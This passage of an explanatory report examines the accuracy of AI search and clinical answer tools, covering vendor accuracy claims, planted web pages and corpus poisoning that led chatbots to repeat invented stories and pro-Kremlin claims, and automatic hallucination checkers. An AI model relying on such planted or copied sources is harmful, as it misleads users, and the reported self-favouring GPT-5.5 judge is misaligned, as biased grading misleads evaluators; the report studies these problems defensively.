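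*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies, also found no problem with fabricated citations. The tool did best on questions that guidelines answer, but its accuracy varied in complex cases. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries rated about 88% of the tool's answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. The clinicians were the study's own authors, and they covered only 10 common conditions.

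Two larger studies in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether OpenEvidence is better than general models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) appeared first as a preprint and then in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. In the published study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool. OpenEvidence scored 62.6% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. EMARKETER cites the fact that OpenAI created HealthBench as a reason for caution.

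OpenEvidence responded by accusing the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. According to a news report in JMIR, the company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had published the paper after it refused. Adam Rodman, a doctor not involved in the study, agreed that the study had limitations but considered it consistent with much of the other research.

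In the other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points.

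OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although the researchers were independent of the company and agreed on the method in advance. Only 1.2% of the doctors contacted completed the survey. Differences in the questions may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, and they say the other study's questions came from a hospital-style enterprise version of ChatGPT. Doctors may ask each tool different kinds of questions.

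The ratings for sources are weaker evidence than those for accuracy. OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, at 38.8 points, but in the main analysis the doctors saw the answers without citations and could judge only the sources mentioned in the text. The results were similar when a second group saw the citations, but agreement between doctors on which answer was easier to verify was close to chance (a kappa of 9%). A preference for one answer's sources also doesn't show that they support its claims. None of these evaluations measured OpenEvidence's citation recall or precision.

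### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces Technologies, based in Texas, made a much more precise claim about errors. Unlike a web answer tool, its product summarised patients' electronic health records and drafted clinical notes for hospital staff, so the source to check was the patient's own record. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product and that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for the company's clients.

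Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The two rates are equal, and the names alone don't show how a critical error differs from a severe one or what the 100,000 refers to. The 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors if it refers to summaries, but could contain more than 1,000 if it refers to statements and each summary has 20.

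The Texas attorney general investigated the company under the state's consumer protection law and announced a settlement in September 2024. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes the state's allegation that the advertised rate was "likely inaccurate", a weaker claim than a finding that it was false.

Under the settlement, Pieces must either clearly disclose the definition of any such metric in its advertising or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. The company must also warn customers about misuse that could increase the risk of harm to individuals. These duties last five years, though Pieces can ask the state to end them after one.

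Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that the agreement concerned only that rate and that the attorney general's press release had misrepresented the agreement. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the rate was accurate.

### What federal law asks of an accuracy claim

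The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. It requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim, including any number, before they advertise it.

In 2025, the FTC applied this rule to Workado, which advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy, and the company had trained or adjusted the underlying model to work well only on academic writing. Workado settled and agreed not to make claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence. The same reasoning would apply if the maker of a medical tool tested it on examination questions and advertised the result to doctors as its accuracy in practice.

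### What an error rate must specify

Other people can test an advertised error rate only if the company specifies five things:

- The unit is what the company counts, such as an answer, a statement or a citation. In the first SourceCheckup study, GPT-4 with web search failed on about 30% of statements but nearly half of answers.
- The denominator is the set of units over which the company calculates the rate. Among claims with an exact quotation, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Opus 5 look almost equal in the study by Zhang and colleagues, with full support for 36% and 38%. Among all claims, the figures are 13% and 37%.
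- The definition of error determines which units fail. Claude Opus 5 fully supported 37.1% of its claims, but 97.7% would pass if partial support were enough.
- The sample is the material tested and how the company chose it. GPT-4's results were worse on questions from Reddit than on those from the Mayo Clinic or UpToDate.
- The grader is the person or program that decides what counts as an error. When Feng and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a judge, it strongly favoured its own answers, which the doctors had ranked last.

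The sample must also be large enough for the claim. By the same calculation as for random checks of a research report, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen units and find no errors to support a claim of fewer than 1 error per 100,000 units. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours. A company could use an automatic checker for most of the checking, but it would need to know how often the checker misses an error. If the checker misses half the errors, the true error rate is twice the measured one.

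### How health care studies evaluate these systems

Academic studies often leave out some of the same information. Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies of health care RAG systems in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, August 2026).

| What the studies reported | Studies | Share |
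|---|---|---|
| A test of retrieval on its own | 47 of 157 | 29.9% |
| A test of whether answers were faithful to the retrieved evidence | 41 of 157 | 26.1% |
| A detailed check of evidence for parts of an answer | 22 of 157 | 14.0% |
| A formal safety evaluation | 45 of 157 | 28.7% |
| A test in clinical work or deployment | 17 of 157 | 10.8% |
| Agreement between graders, where people graded | 26 of 94 | 27.7% |
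| Safeguards against bias, where a language model graded | 15 of 41 | 36.6% |

Most of the studies tested only the final output, so a hospital cannot tell whether a wrong answer occurred because the search missed a guideline or because the model misread it. These faults need different repairs. Where studies do not report how closely graders agreed, readers also cannot tell whether another doctor would have given the same system a similar score.

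Zhao and colleagues counted what the studies reported, so some may have included unreported checks. But 140 of the 157 studies took place entirely outside clinical work. Those 140 can measure whether an answer is accurate or supported, but not whether a doctor with a waiting patient opens the source, notices an error and changes the treatment.

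## False and machine-written pages among the sources

In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first, ahead of fictional reporters and some real colleagues who had given permission. The site had little traffic, but he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

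Retrieval and writing both worked normally. Google had indexed the article, and there was little else to find because, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted, almost nobody looks for the subject. The model summarised the page accurately. An answer like this can have 100% citation recall and precision, since the cited page states everything in the answer.

Germain also wrote about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview brought up his website and described officers in Portland and Miami who do not exist. A reader who opened the link could have seen that the claim came from one journalist's personal site, but Germain worries that few people open it.

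The trick did not always work. *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), an article by the search consultant Lily Ray in Search Engine Journal, quotes Germain's finding that Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not repeat the ranking. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article naming herself champion, but the AI answer still named Germain. Germain suspects his BBC report helped him, because it repeated the ranking while explaining that it was false.

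Google told the BBC that low-quality results can appear when there is a "data void" (few pages covering a subject), and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. The objection is partly fair, because Germain did not show that a blog post can overturn a well-documented fact. But he also found commercial examples, including one in which an answer about a medical product relied on a fake study that the company behind the product had put online.

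### The Google update that never happened

In 2025, Ray came across a false story that nobody seems to have planted as a test. She asked Perplexity for the latest news about search, and it described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google. A core update is a broad change to how Google ranks pages. Ray knew that Google had not named one in years, so she opened the two citations. Both were AI-written articles on marketing agencies' blogs.

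The agencies' articles did describe the update, so the citations were accurate. Ray's theory is that one AI-written article contained an invented detail, other sites used AI to rewrite the article, and the copies then looked like confirmation. She has not shown which page came first. In 2026, she could still get ChatGPT and Google's AI products to explain how the update had changed search results, although a model seemed to detect the problem when she questioned it further.

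In January 2026, Ray ran her own test by publishing an AI-written article about another imaginary update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within a day, AI Overviews repeated the story, with her site as the only source, and connected the pizza to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but warned that the announcement did not match Google's official communications.

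### How often AI search cites machine-written pages

These cases don't show how common such pages are. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for AI-generated text among the sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They entered 712 English questions (280 about the environment, 257 about health and 175 about politics) through each product's ordinary website. The health and politics questions came from people who had used AI search in spring 2025. One of these questions was whether children should get their second measles vaccine early during an outbreak. The environmental questions came from users of a climate chatbot in 2023.

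The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers extracted text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, labelled 3,056 of these (16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

| Engine | Pages cited per answer | Cited pages labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% |
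| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% |

ChatGPT had the lowest share but cited the most pages, so its average answer still included about one labelled page, compared with about two for Copilot. By topic, the share was highest for health, at 16.3%, followed by the environment at 13.3% and politics at 11%. The environment had the largest number of labelled pages, and Allaham and Diakopoulos name it as the worst topic, even though health had a larger share. The percentages for engines and topics are probably too low, because the totals include pages whose text the researchers could not extract.

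#### The detector's errors

Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts, but it missed 33 (31%) of 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. If it missed the same share of machine-written cited pages and never mislabelled human writing, about 23% of cited pages would be machine-written, instead of 16%. The test on 200 human-written texts was too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 1.5%, which would lower the estimate to about 22%.

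Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore present 16% as a lower bound. That is reasonable if the detector rarely mistakes human writing for AI, but their evidence for this comes from research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles written before 2022, whereas the cited pages also included government sites and niche sites about health and the environment. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a person had written a page and used AI only to correct the language. They checked 200 of the labelled pages for a statement about AI use and found none.

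A machine-written page may be accurate, and the audit did not test whether the pages were. Some of the labelled pages were on US government sites, mainly an archive of medical papers. Another 28 came from Factually, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and says on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard".

Most of the pages labelled as AI-generated came from obscure websites. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of these pages. Blocking the 35 sites with the most such pages would have removed only about a quarter of them.

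### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that present themselves as ordinary news outlets. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, believes the network publishes mainly to influence chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard counted nearly 300 active sites in the network in 2026 and 6.3 million articles published by the network in 2025.

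NewsGuard tests chatbots with false claims from its own database. In its 2026 audit of Claude, it used three types of prompt for each claim: an innocent prompt about whether the claim was true, a leading prompt worded as if it was, and a malign prompt meant to get the chatbot to produce disinformation.

| Test | Chatbots | False claims | Answers that repeated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10 | 15 spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
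| August 2025 | 10 | Various claims in the news | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 | 10 claims in the news | More than 28% |
| April 2026 | Claude only | 10 pro-Kremlin claims | 15% (innocent and leading prompts), 20% (malign prompts) |

The March 2025 figures appear in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025), and the August figures appear in a report by Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. The January figure comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the 11 chatbots again in May 2026, but its public summary includes no overall rate.

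The August 2025 rate was almost double the 18% of a year earlier. NewsGuard attributes this to chatbots no longer refusing to answer and starting to search the web. Part of the increase came from chatbots attempting more answers, since a chatbot that refuses a question doesn't repeat a false claim.

#### What Claude cited

The most detailed recent results come from NewsGuard's report *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), which covers the free version of Claude in late April. Claude had repeated the fewest false claims in each of NewsGuard's seven audits since March 2025. This time it repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to innocent and leading prompts, citing Russian state-affiliated media in all three.

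In one case, Claude confirmed a false claim that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying every month while crossing the Tisza river to avoid the draft. It cited a Pravda site that supported the claim and an article by the Russian state outlet RT that gave 45 deaths in total. A reader who checked the citations would have seen that the RT article didn't match the claim, but would have found support for it on the Pravda page.

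Claude also accepted a story that the French magazine *Le Point* had found 20,000 wounded Ukrainian soldiers deserting in France. The story came from a fake video with the magazine's logo. Claude cited a Pravda site and apparently did not search *Le Point*'s own website, where a real report would have appeared.

#### What the percentages measure

NewsGuard chooses claims that it already knows to be false, and some of its prompts assume those claims are true or ask for disinformation. Its percentages therefore do not estimate how often ordinary users receive propaganda. The samples are also small. Even if every answer were independent, a result of 3 in 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, and answers about the same claim are not fully independent. Including the malign prompts, the total rose from 3 failures in 45 in May 2025 to 5 in 30 in April, a difference that chance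 could easily produce. Marchl and colleagues call the April result a sharp increase because Claude had previously cited Russian state-affiliated sources in only 4% of answers to similar prompts.

It is also hard to tell whether the Pravda network caused the errors. When an invented story concerns an obscure subject, the sites that spread it may be the only ones covering that subject, so a search can find them even if they publish little else. To separate the effect of sparse coverage from that of deliberate flooding, researchers would have to compare claims on well-covered and poorly covered subjects and record which pages each chatbot retrieved.

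Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a non-profit that audits algorithms, suggested to NewsGuard that news reports about the network may have helped its sites. Search engines rank pages partly by how many others link to them, so an article that links to a Pravda site to expose it can also raise the site's ranking. Germain gave a similar explanation for his victory over Notopoulos.

Excluding the Pravda network's sites would not keep all of its stories out of chatbots' answers. In August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated an invented quotation in which the speaker of Moldova's parliament compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder traces the story to the network, but Perplexity cited social media posts for it.

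### Corpus poisoning

Corpus poisoning means placing false or misleading documents where a retrieval system will find them. Research has established that someone can change a system's answers this way without access to the model, because the model writes from whatever the search returns. The tests by Germain and Ray are harmless examples. Allaham and Diakopoulos discuss poisoning alongside the promotional articles that companies publish to appear in AI recommendations.

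Such an experiment can show that an attack is possible, but not how often attacks happen. A planted document supports the false claim it was written to spread, so someone has to judge the document itself, preferably before the system can retrieve it. The same applies to an organisation's internal collection if many people can add files to it.

### Why repetition is not corroboration

Perplexity cited two blogs for the imaginary update. If one had copied the other, together they were no better evidence than a single blog.

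Suppose a page is four times more likely to assert a claim when the claim is true than when it is false, and a reader starts with even odds that the claim is true. One page asserting the claim raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If five pages assert it independently, the reader can multiply the odds by four for each page, which gives 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024 to 1. But if the other four pages automatically copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether it was true or false, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

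Many real pages fall between independent reports and exact copies. Suppose an author who investigates asserts the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false, but each author after the first has a 50% chance of copying the first page without checking. If the first page asserts the claim, each later page will assert it 90% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false. The first page multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, but each later page that agrees multiplies them by only 1.5. Starting from even odds, five agreeing pages therefore give 4 × 1.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 20 to 1.

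The factor of four is also too high for pages by some authors. A company that ranks its own product first would probably do so whether or not the product was best, so its ranking should barely change the odds. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited such a ranking in about 44% of searches for the best product in a category.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If Ray had put the odds of a named Google update at 1 to 100, two independent reports would have raised them only to 16 to 100, a probability of about 14%. A reader without her knowledge might start at even odds, which the same two reports would raise to 16 to 1.

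A reader can judge whether pages are independent by asking how each author learned the claim. Pages that share an odd phrase or the same mistake, or that all link to one original, probably have a common source. A reader usually does better to look for the person or organisation that would know, which was Google for the update and *Le Point* for the story about deserters.

AI systems don't always give more weight to a brand's official page. Ahrefs, a company that sells marketing software, tested eight AI tools on a brand it had invented. According to PPC Land, almost all of the tools used false details from other websites even though the brand's official page denied those details. A critic objected that the brand had no history or outside recognition, so the experiment was not a fair test of truth against lies. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about established companies, but a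 new company could be in much the same position as the invented brand.

### What oversight of a corpus involves

A reader who spots a false page can reject the answer based on it, but the system may retrieve the same page for the next person who asks. The system's operator can prevent this by controlling the corpus, starting with rules about what may enter it. A hospital might admit national guidelines and its own approved procedures, exclude manufacturers' brochures, and name someone to decide doubtful cases.

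Nobody can review the open web this way. The four engines in the synthetic-sources audit cited 7,675 websites in answer to 712 questions. At ten minutes per website, a reviewer would need almost 1,300 hours to check them all, and 59% of the sites appeared only once. Operators therefore depend on automatic ranking and lists of trusted or blocked sites. A website's high score is not enough, since Google AI Overviews often cited credible sites for claims those sites did not support.

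Each document also needs a record of who wrote it, where the operator obtained it and whether it is an original or a copy. With these records, a system could group copies and treat the Pravda network as one source instead of nearly 300.

Outdated sources need similar care. If a new guideline lowers the recommended dose of a drug, an answer that quotes the old one can have an accurate citation and still be dangerous. The operator should mark the old version as superseded and link it to its replacement. Deleting it may be a mistake, because someone investigating a past treatment might need to know what the guideline recommended at the time.

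A search system usually works from an index built from earlier copies of documents, so passages from a deleted file can keep appearing until the operator updates the index. Stored answers may contain them too. After removing a document, the operator should repeat the questions that exposed the problem and confirm that the false claim is gone. Copies can also survive elsewhere on the web. Ray deleted her pizza article after people told her it was circulating through news feeds and sites that republish other people's pages.

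#### Sources with an interest in the answer

A source may be genuine, current and accurately cited, but have a financial interest that changes how a reader should take it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a way to record whether an answer has left out such an interest. A reviewer makes four judgments about each combination of a question, a source and an answer:

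- *I* is 1 if the source has a relationship with the subject, such as ownership or sponsorship.
- *A* is 1 if the answer adopts the source's claim.
- *M* is 1 if the relationship affects how a reader should interpret the claim.
- *D* is 1 if the answer adequately discloses the relationship.

Otherwise, each value is 0. The result is *I* × *A* × *M* × (1 − *D*), so it equals 1 only when an answer adopts a claim and omits a relationship that matters. When an answer recommends a laptop based on a review by someone who earns a commission on its sales, the result is 1 if the answer doesn't mention the commission and 0 if it does.

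A promotional tone does not prove a relationship, so the reviewer needs evidence such as ownership records or a sponsorship notice. The reviewer judges saved versions of the source and the answer, so later changes to the page do not alter the record. If any of the four judgments is unknown, the case remains unresolved. This keeps reviewers from treating a lack of evidence as independence, but it leaves many cases open. The rule settles 16 of the 81 possible combinations of yes, no and unknown. A looser rule that cleared an answer as soon as one judgment ruled out an omission would settle 66.

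Zhou and colleagues tested only whether their program follows its own rules. It gave the expected result for all 81 combinations and rejected 192 deliberately damaged records. These records were artificial, with the judgments already filled in. The researchers state that they have not tested the method on real web pages, measured whether reviewers agree, or shown that it improves answers.

The method also covers only one kind of problem. It could flag Germain's article, since he owned the website and had ranked himself first, but it would probably miss the agencies' articles about the imaginary update, because someone with no relationship to a subject can still write a false report about it.

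### Closed collections and the open web

A closed collection keeps out most of the pages described here. Climate Q&A, the chatbot that supplied questions for the synthetic-sources audit, answers from more than 14,000 pages of reports by two international scientific bodies, one on climate change and the other on biodiversity. Publishing a blog post does not add it to that collection. The operator also knows what the system can retrieve and can therefore rerun the same test questions whenever the collection changes.

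But the system can't report a finding published after its newest document, or a correction that nobody has added. It may also present one institution's view as all the evidence. Five passages from one report are not five independent sources, just as five copies of a web page are not. And the model can still misread a good document, as the legal research tools did with real court decisions.

An open web search is more useful for recent events and local information, but there may be few other pages on these subjects to contradict a false one. Germain advises people to trust AI search more for something like Plato's main ideas, which many sources describe in the same way, than for product recommendations or breaking news.

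An operator can search a closed collection first and clearly label anything that comes from the wider web. For high-stakes questions, it may be safer for the system to decline when the collection has no answer, but this makes the product less useful. Ask Practical Law AI, for example, left many legal questions unanswered.

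## Programs that check answers against their sources

An operator can keep poor documents out of a corpus, but a model can still misread the good ones. Developers look for these errors with automatic checkers, which are usually language models. Researchers use these checkers too, because tens of thousands of claims are too many to check by hand. Xu and colleagues' audit of Google AI Overviews and the DeepTRACE audit of research agents each relied on one.

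### From an answer to a verdict

A typical checker splits an answer into claims, finds the passage relevant to each claim and judges whether the passage supports it. The product then flags, rewrites or withholds any claim that fails.

Suppose an answer says that a clinic gives free flu vaccinations. The clinic's leaflet says in one paragraph that the vaccinations are free, and in the next that this applies only to people over 65. The answer would mislead anyone younger, so a good checker should flag it.

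The checker first has to split the sentence into two claims that each make sense alone. If the second comes out as "they are free", the search query doesn't specify what is free, and the search may return a paragraph about parking. The checker can also miss a claim, which then goes unchecked. The model that extracted claims for Xu and colleagues missed about one fact in six. Microsoft has developed a research tool, Claimify, just for extracting claims from a model's output.

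The search for a passage can lead to wrong approvals and wrong rejections. If it returns only the leaflet's first paragraph, the judging model will approve the claim that vaccinations are free, which is reasonable given the text it received. If it misses the leaflet, the model will reject the true claim that the clinic gives vaccinations. Some checkers avoid the search by reading all the supplied documents, but they can only take documents up to a certain length.

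The judging model then classifies the passage as implying the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. This classification can be wrong even when the model has both paragraphs, for example if it fails to account for the word "only".

Whether anyone can notice a checker's mistake depends on what the product does with a sentence the checker rejects. If the product flags the sentence, the reader can still see it and compare it with the source. If it withholds the sentence, the reader loses true information whenever the checker is wrong. If it rewrites the sentence, it may also replace a true statement with a false one without leaving any sign of the change.

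### Google's double-check button

In September 2023, Google added a checker to Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Users could press a button to search the web for content that agreed or disagreed with each statement in an answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Can Now Check Bard's Answers* (2023) quotes Google's promise that Bard would evaluate "whether there is content across the web to substantiate it". Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product at Google, went further in an interview for Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself*, suggesting that Google might have created "the first language model that admits it has made a mistake".

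The button coloured the statements in the answer. A help page, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, still explained the colours in March 2026:

- Green meant that Google Search had found content likely to be similar to the statement.
- Orange meant that it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant.
- No highlight meant that there was too little information to evaluate the statement, or that the statement was not meant to be factual.

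Orange could therefore mean either that a page contradicted the statement or that there were no pages on the subject. The user had to click on the statement to find out which. The feature also skipped some content, such as code and certain tables, so figures in a table could go unchecked.

The button compared statements with Google Search results rather than the answer's own sources, and the help page warned that a green statement's link might not lead to what Gemini had used. A green highlight could give the reader a new source, but it did not verify an existing citation. It could also mislead the reader if the new source was false. For the imaginary Google update that Lily Ray investigated, the button could have found the same agency blogs by searching for similar content and coloured the statement green.

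Evidence on how well the button worked is mostly anecdotal, and there seems to be no systematic test of how often the highlights were right. Platformer's reporter tried it on an answer about the band Radiohead, and it correctly marked a sentence that said they had won nine Brit Awards, when they had won none. Krawczyk described using it on advice about the smell of cooked swordfish. The reporter also noted that users often still had to open the links to make sure Bard had interpreted the pages correctly.

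Platformer asked why Google did not run the check before showing an answer. Krawczyk replied that many requests, such as those for a poem or an email, don't need one. This explains why Google would not check every answer, but not why users had to request a check on factual ones. People who already doubt an answer are the most likely to press the button.

By October 2026, the help page had become Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and no longer mentioned double-checking. Google appears to have removed the feature, leaving users with links to related content. Google's *Release Notes* for the Gemini app do not list the removal in their entries from late September 2025 to July 2026.

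### Microsoft's detection and correction service

Microsoft sells its checker to developers as part of Azure AI Content Safety, a set of tools for filtering what AI applications produce. It released the checker in March 2024 and added a correction feature that September. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (2024), the launch post by the user katelynrothney, said the feature would correct hallucinations "in real-time before users of generative AI applications encounter them". It also said that worries about hallucination had held back AI in medicine and that correction would help remove this obstacle.

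Microsoft's service compares an answer only with documents that the developer supplies. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had trained a model to decide whether a source implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Developers had previously asked a language model whether an answer matched its source, and Microsoft said this missed too many unsupported claims. If correction is on, the service sends each unsupported sentence back to a language model with the source. The model rewrites the sentence to match the source, or the service may delete the sentence if the source contains nothing related.

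In one example from Microsoft's developer documentation, *Groundedness detection*, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the answer is 5%. The source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%," which matches the source's number but leaves out its date. A customer who asks in 2026 would still receive an unsupported answer, because the source doesn't give the current rate, and the answer would now appear to have passed a check.

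In another example, the service changes the date of the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066 because the source gives 1066. If the answer had been right and the source wrong, the same process would have replaced the true date with the false one. Microsoft advises developers in its documentation to keep their sources accurate and up to date. According to The Decoder, the company said at the launch that correction makes answers more consistent with their sources but does not guarantee accuracy.

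Outside tests of the detector give very different results. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) found that it caught 80% of unsupported texts and that 78% of its flags were right. In Shelf's *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*, a test on a company blog, it caught only 35%, and 73% of its flags were right. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested whether three existing tools, including Microsoft's, could find the exact unsupported words. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were only 22% to 24%. Blue Guardrails makes a competing checker, as does the company Emery and colleagues work for. None of these tests covered the rewriting step, which can do the most damage when it goes wrong.

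Microsoft still offered both functions in 2026. Its documentation in May described correction as a preview, more than a year and a half after the launch, and limited support to English. In August, its product page advertised the service as a way to "identify and correct generative AI hallucinations" and to ensure that outputs were reliable and accurate. That description omitted the caution about accuracy that Microsoft had given at the launch.

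### How well checkers do in tests

Researchers test a checker by giving it claims and texts for which they already know the right verdict. One widely used collection, LLM-AggreFact, comes from *MiniCheck* (2024), which combined several existing datasets. The paper's main result was a small model that was as accurate as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost, so a developer can afford to check every sentence of every answer. The model had 770 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and was trained to recognise realistic factual errors written by GPT-4.

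Emery and colleagues tested seven checkers, including a later, larger version of MiniCheck, on 6,500 examples. Each example paired a text with several passages, and half of the texts were unsupported.

| Checker, spring 2025 | Correct verdicts | Unsupported texts caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 82.1% | 93.2% | 76.4% |
| Bespoke MiniCheck 7B | 80.8% | 94.4% | 74.4% |
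| Patronus Lynx 8B | 80.8% | 91.9% | 75.4% |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 78.7% | 95.0% | 71.9% |
| Azure Groundedness (Microsoft) | 78.4% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Vectara HHEM 2.1 Open | 74.9% | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| Vertex AI Grounding (Google) | 72.7% | 91.5% | 66.8% |

The highest-scoring checker, Quotient Detections, belongs to the researchers' own company, though it led the next two by barely one percentage point. Microsoft's result is probably too high because it leaves out 304 of the longest examples, which its service couldn't process.

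Some of the test was also easier than real use. The researchers created unsupported summaries by pairing summaries with unrelated documents. A checker can detect a mismatch between a summary of a football match and a report on farming much more easily than a missing "only". But each supported text came with ten irrelevant passages, which made the correct evidence harder to find and may have caused extra false alarms.

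The choice of checker mattered most for long texts. Quotient Detections and MiniCheck check one sentence at a time. They did well on short texts but flagged almost everything in long summaries, probably because a sentence such as "It fell by half" means little without the one before. On summaries of medical papers, Quotient Detections was right 63% of the time, compared with 91% for Patronus Lynx, which checks the text as a whole. On one set of short sentences, Quotient Detections did better, with 89% compared with 70% for Patronus Lynx. Microsoft's service was right 50% of the time on summaries of government reports, no better than guessing. A developer would therefore need to test a checker on documents like their own rather than choose it by its average score.

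Blue Guardrails ran a harder test that used real errors. It took 69 questions that health professionals had sent to drug information centres and gave seven language models the official European documents needed to answer them. People then marked the unsupported parts of the 483 answers. Six existing checkers classified 54% to 62% of the answers correctly, while the company's own checker classified 94% correctly.

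These low scores are even weaker than they look. Blue Guardrails says that a program that flagged every answer would be right about 45% of the time, so one that flagged none would be right about 55% of the time. The weakest checker was right slightly less often than that. However, Blue Guardrails created the benchmark, ran the test and sells the winning product. It also set some competitors' thresholds to maximise their F1 scores instead of their accuracy, which may have lowered their reported accuracy. Microsoft's service could process only 294 of the 483 answers, because the rest came with too much source text.

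Sardana (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion after comparing five types of checker on six retrieval applications. Some consistently identified wrong answers, with few misses and few false alarms. The study's code is in a repository belonging to Cleanlab, which makes one of the tools he tested. Because so many of these comparisons are tied to vendors, agreement between them is more informative than any single ranking. Emery and colleagues and Blue Guardrails both found that the big cloud companies' checkers make frequent mistakes and that long source texts cause difficulties.

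#### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests whether models keep to a supplied document when they write long answers. It uses automatic checkers as judges rather than testing the checkers themselves.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, describes the benchmark's original set-up, which had 1,719 tasks, 859 of them private, and documents of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Three models from different companies, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first checked whether an answer was eligible for scoring and then whether the document supported it. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest early score, 83.6%.

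The second version kept the same tasks but changed the judges, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), so a model could score differently in the two versions even if its answers were the same. The task writers were also told to avoid questions that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning, so although the documents cover medicine and law, a high score doesn't show that a model can handle the questions specialists ask about them.

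### How many flags are right

Half of the texts in Emery and colleagues' test were unsupported. Errors are much rarer in most real answers, so a larger share of a checker's flags will be false alarms. The table shows how a hypothetical checker that catches 95% of unsupported claims and clears 95% of supported ones would judge 10,000 claims.

| | 11% of claims unsupported | 1% of claims unsupported |
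|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1,100 | 100 |
| Unsupported claims flagged | 1,045 | 95 |
| Supported claims flagged by mistake | 445 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 16% |
| Unsupported share of cleared claims | 0.6% | 0.05% |

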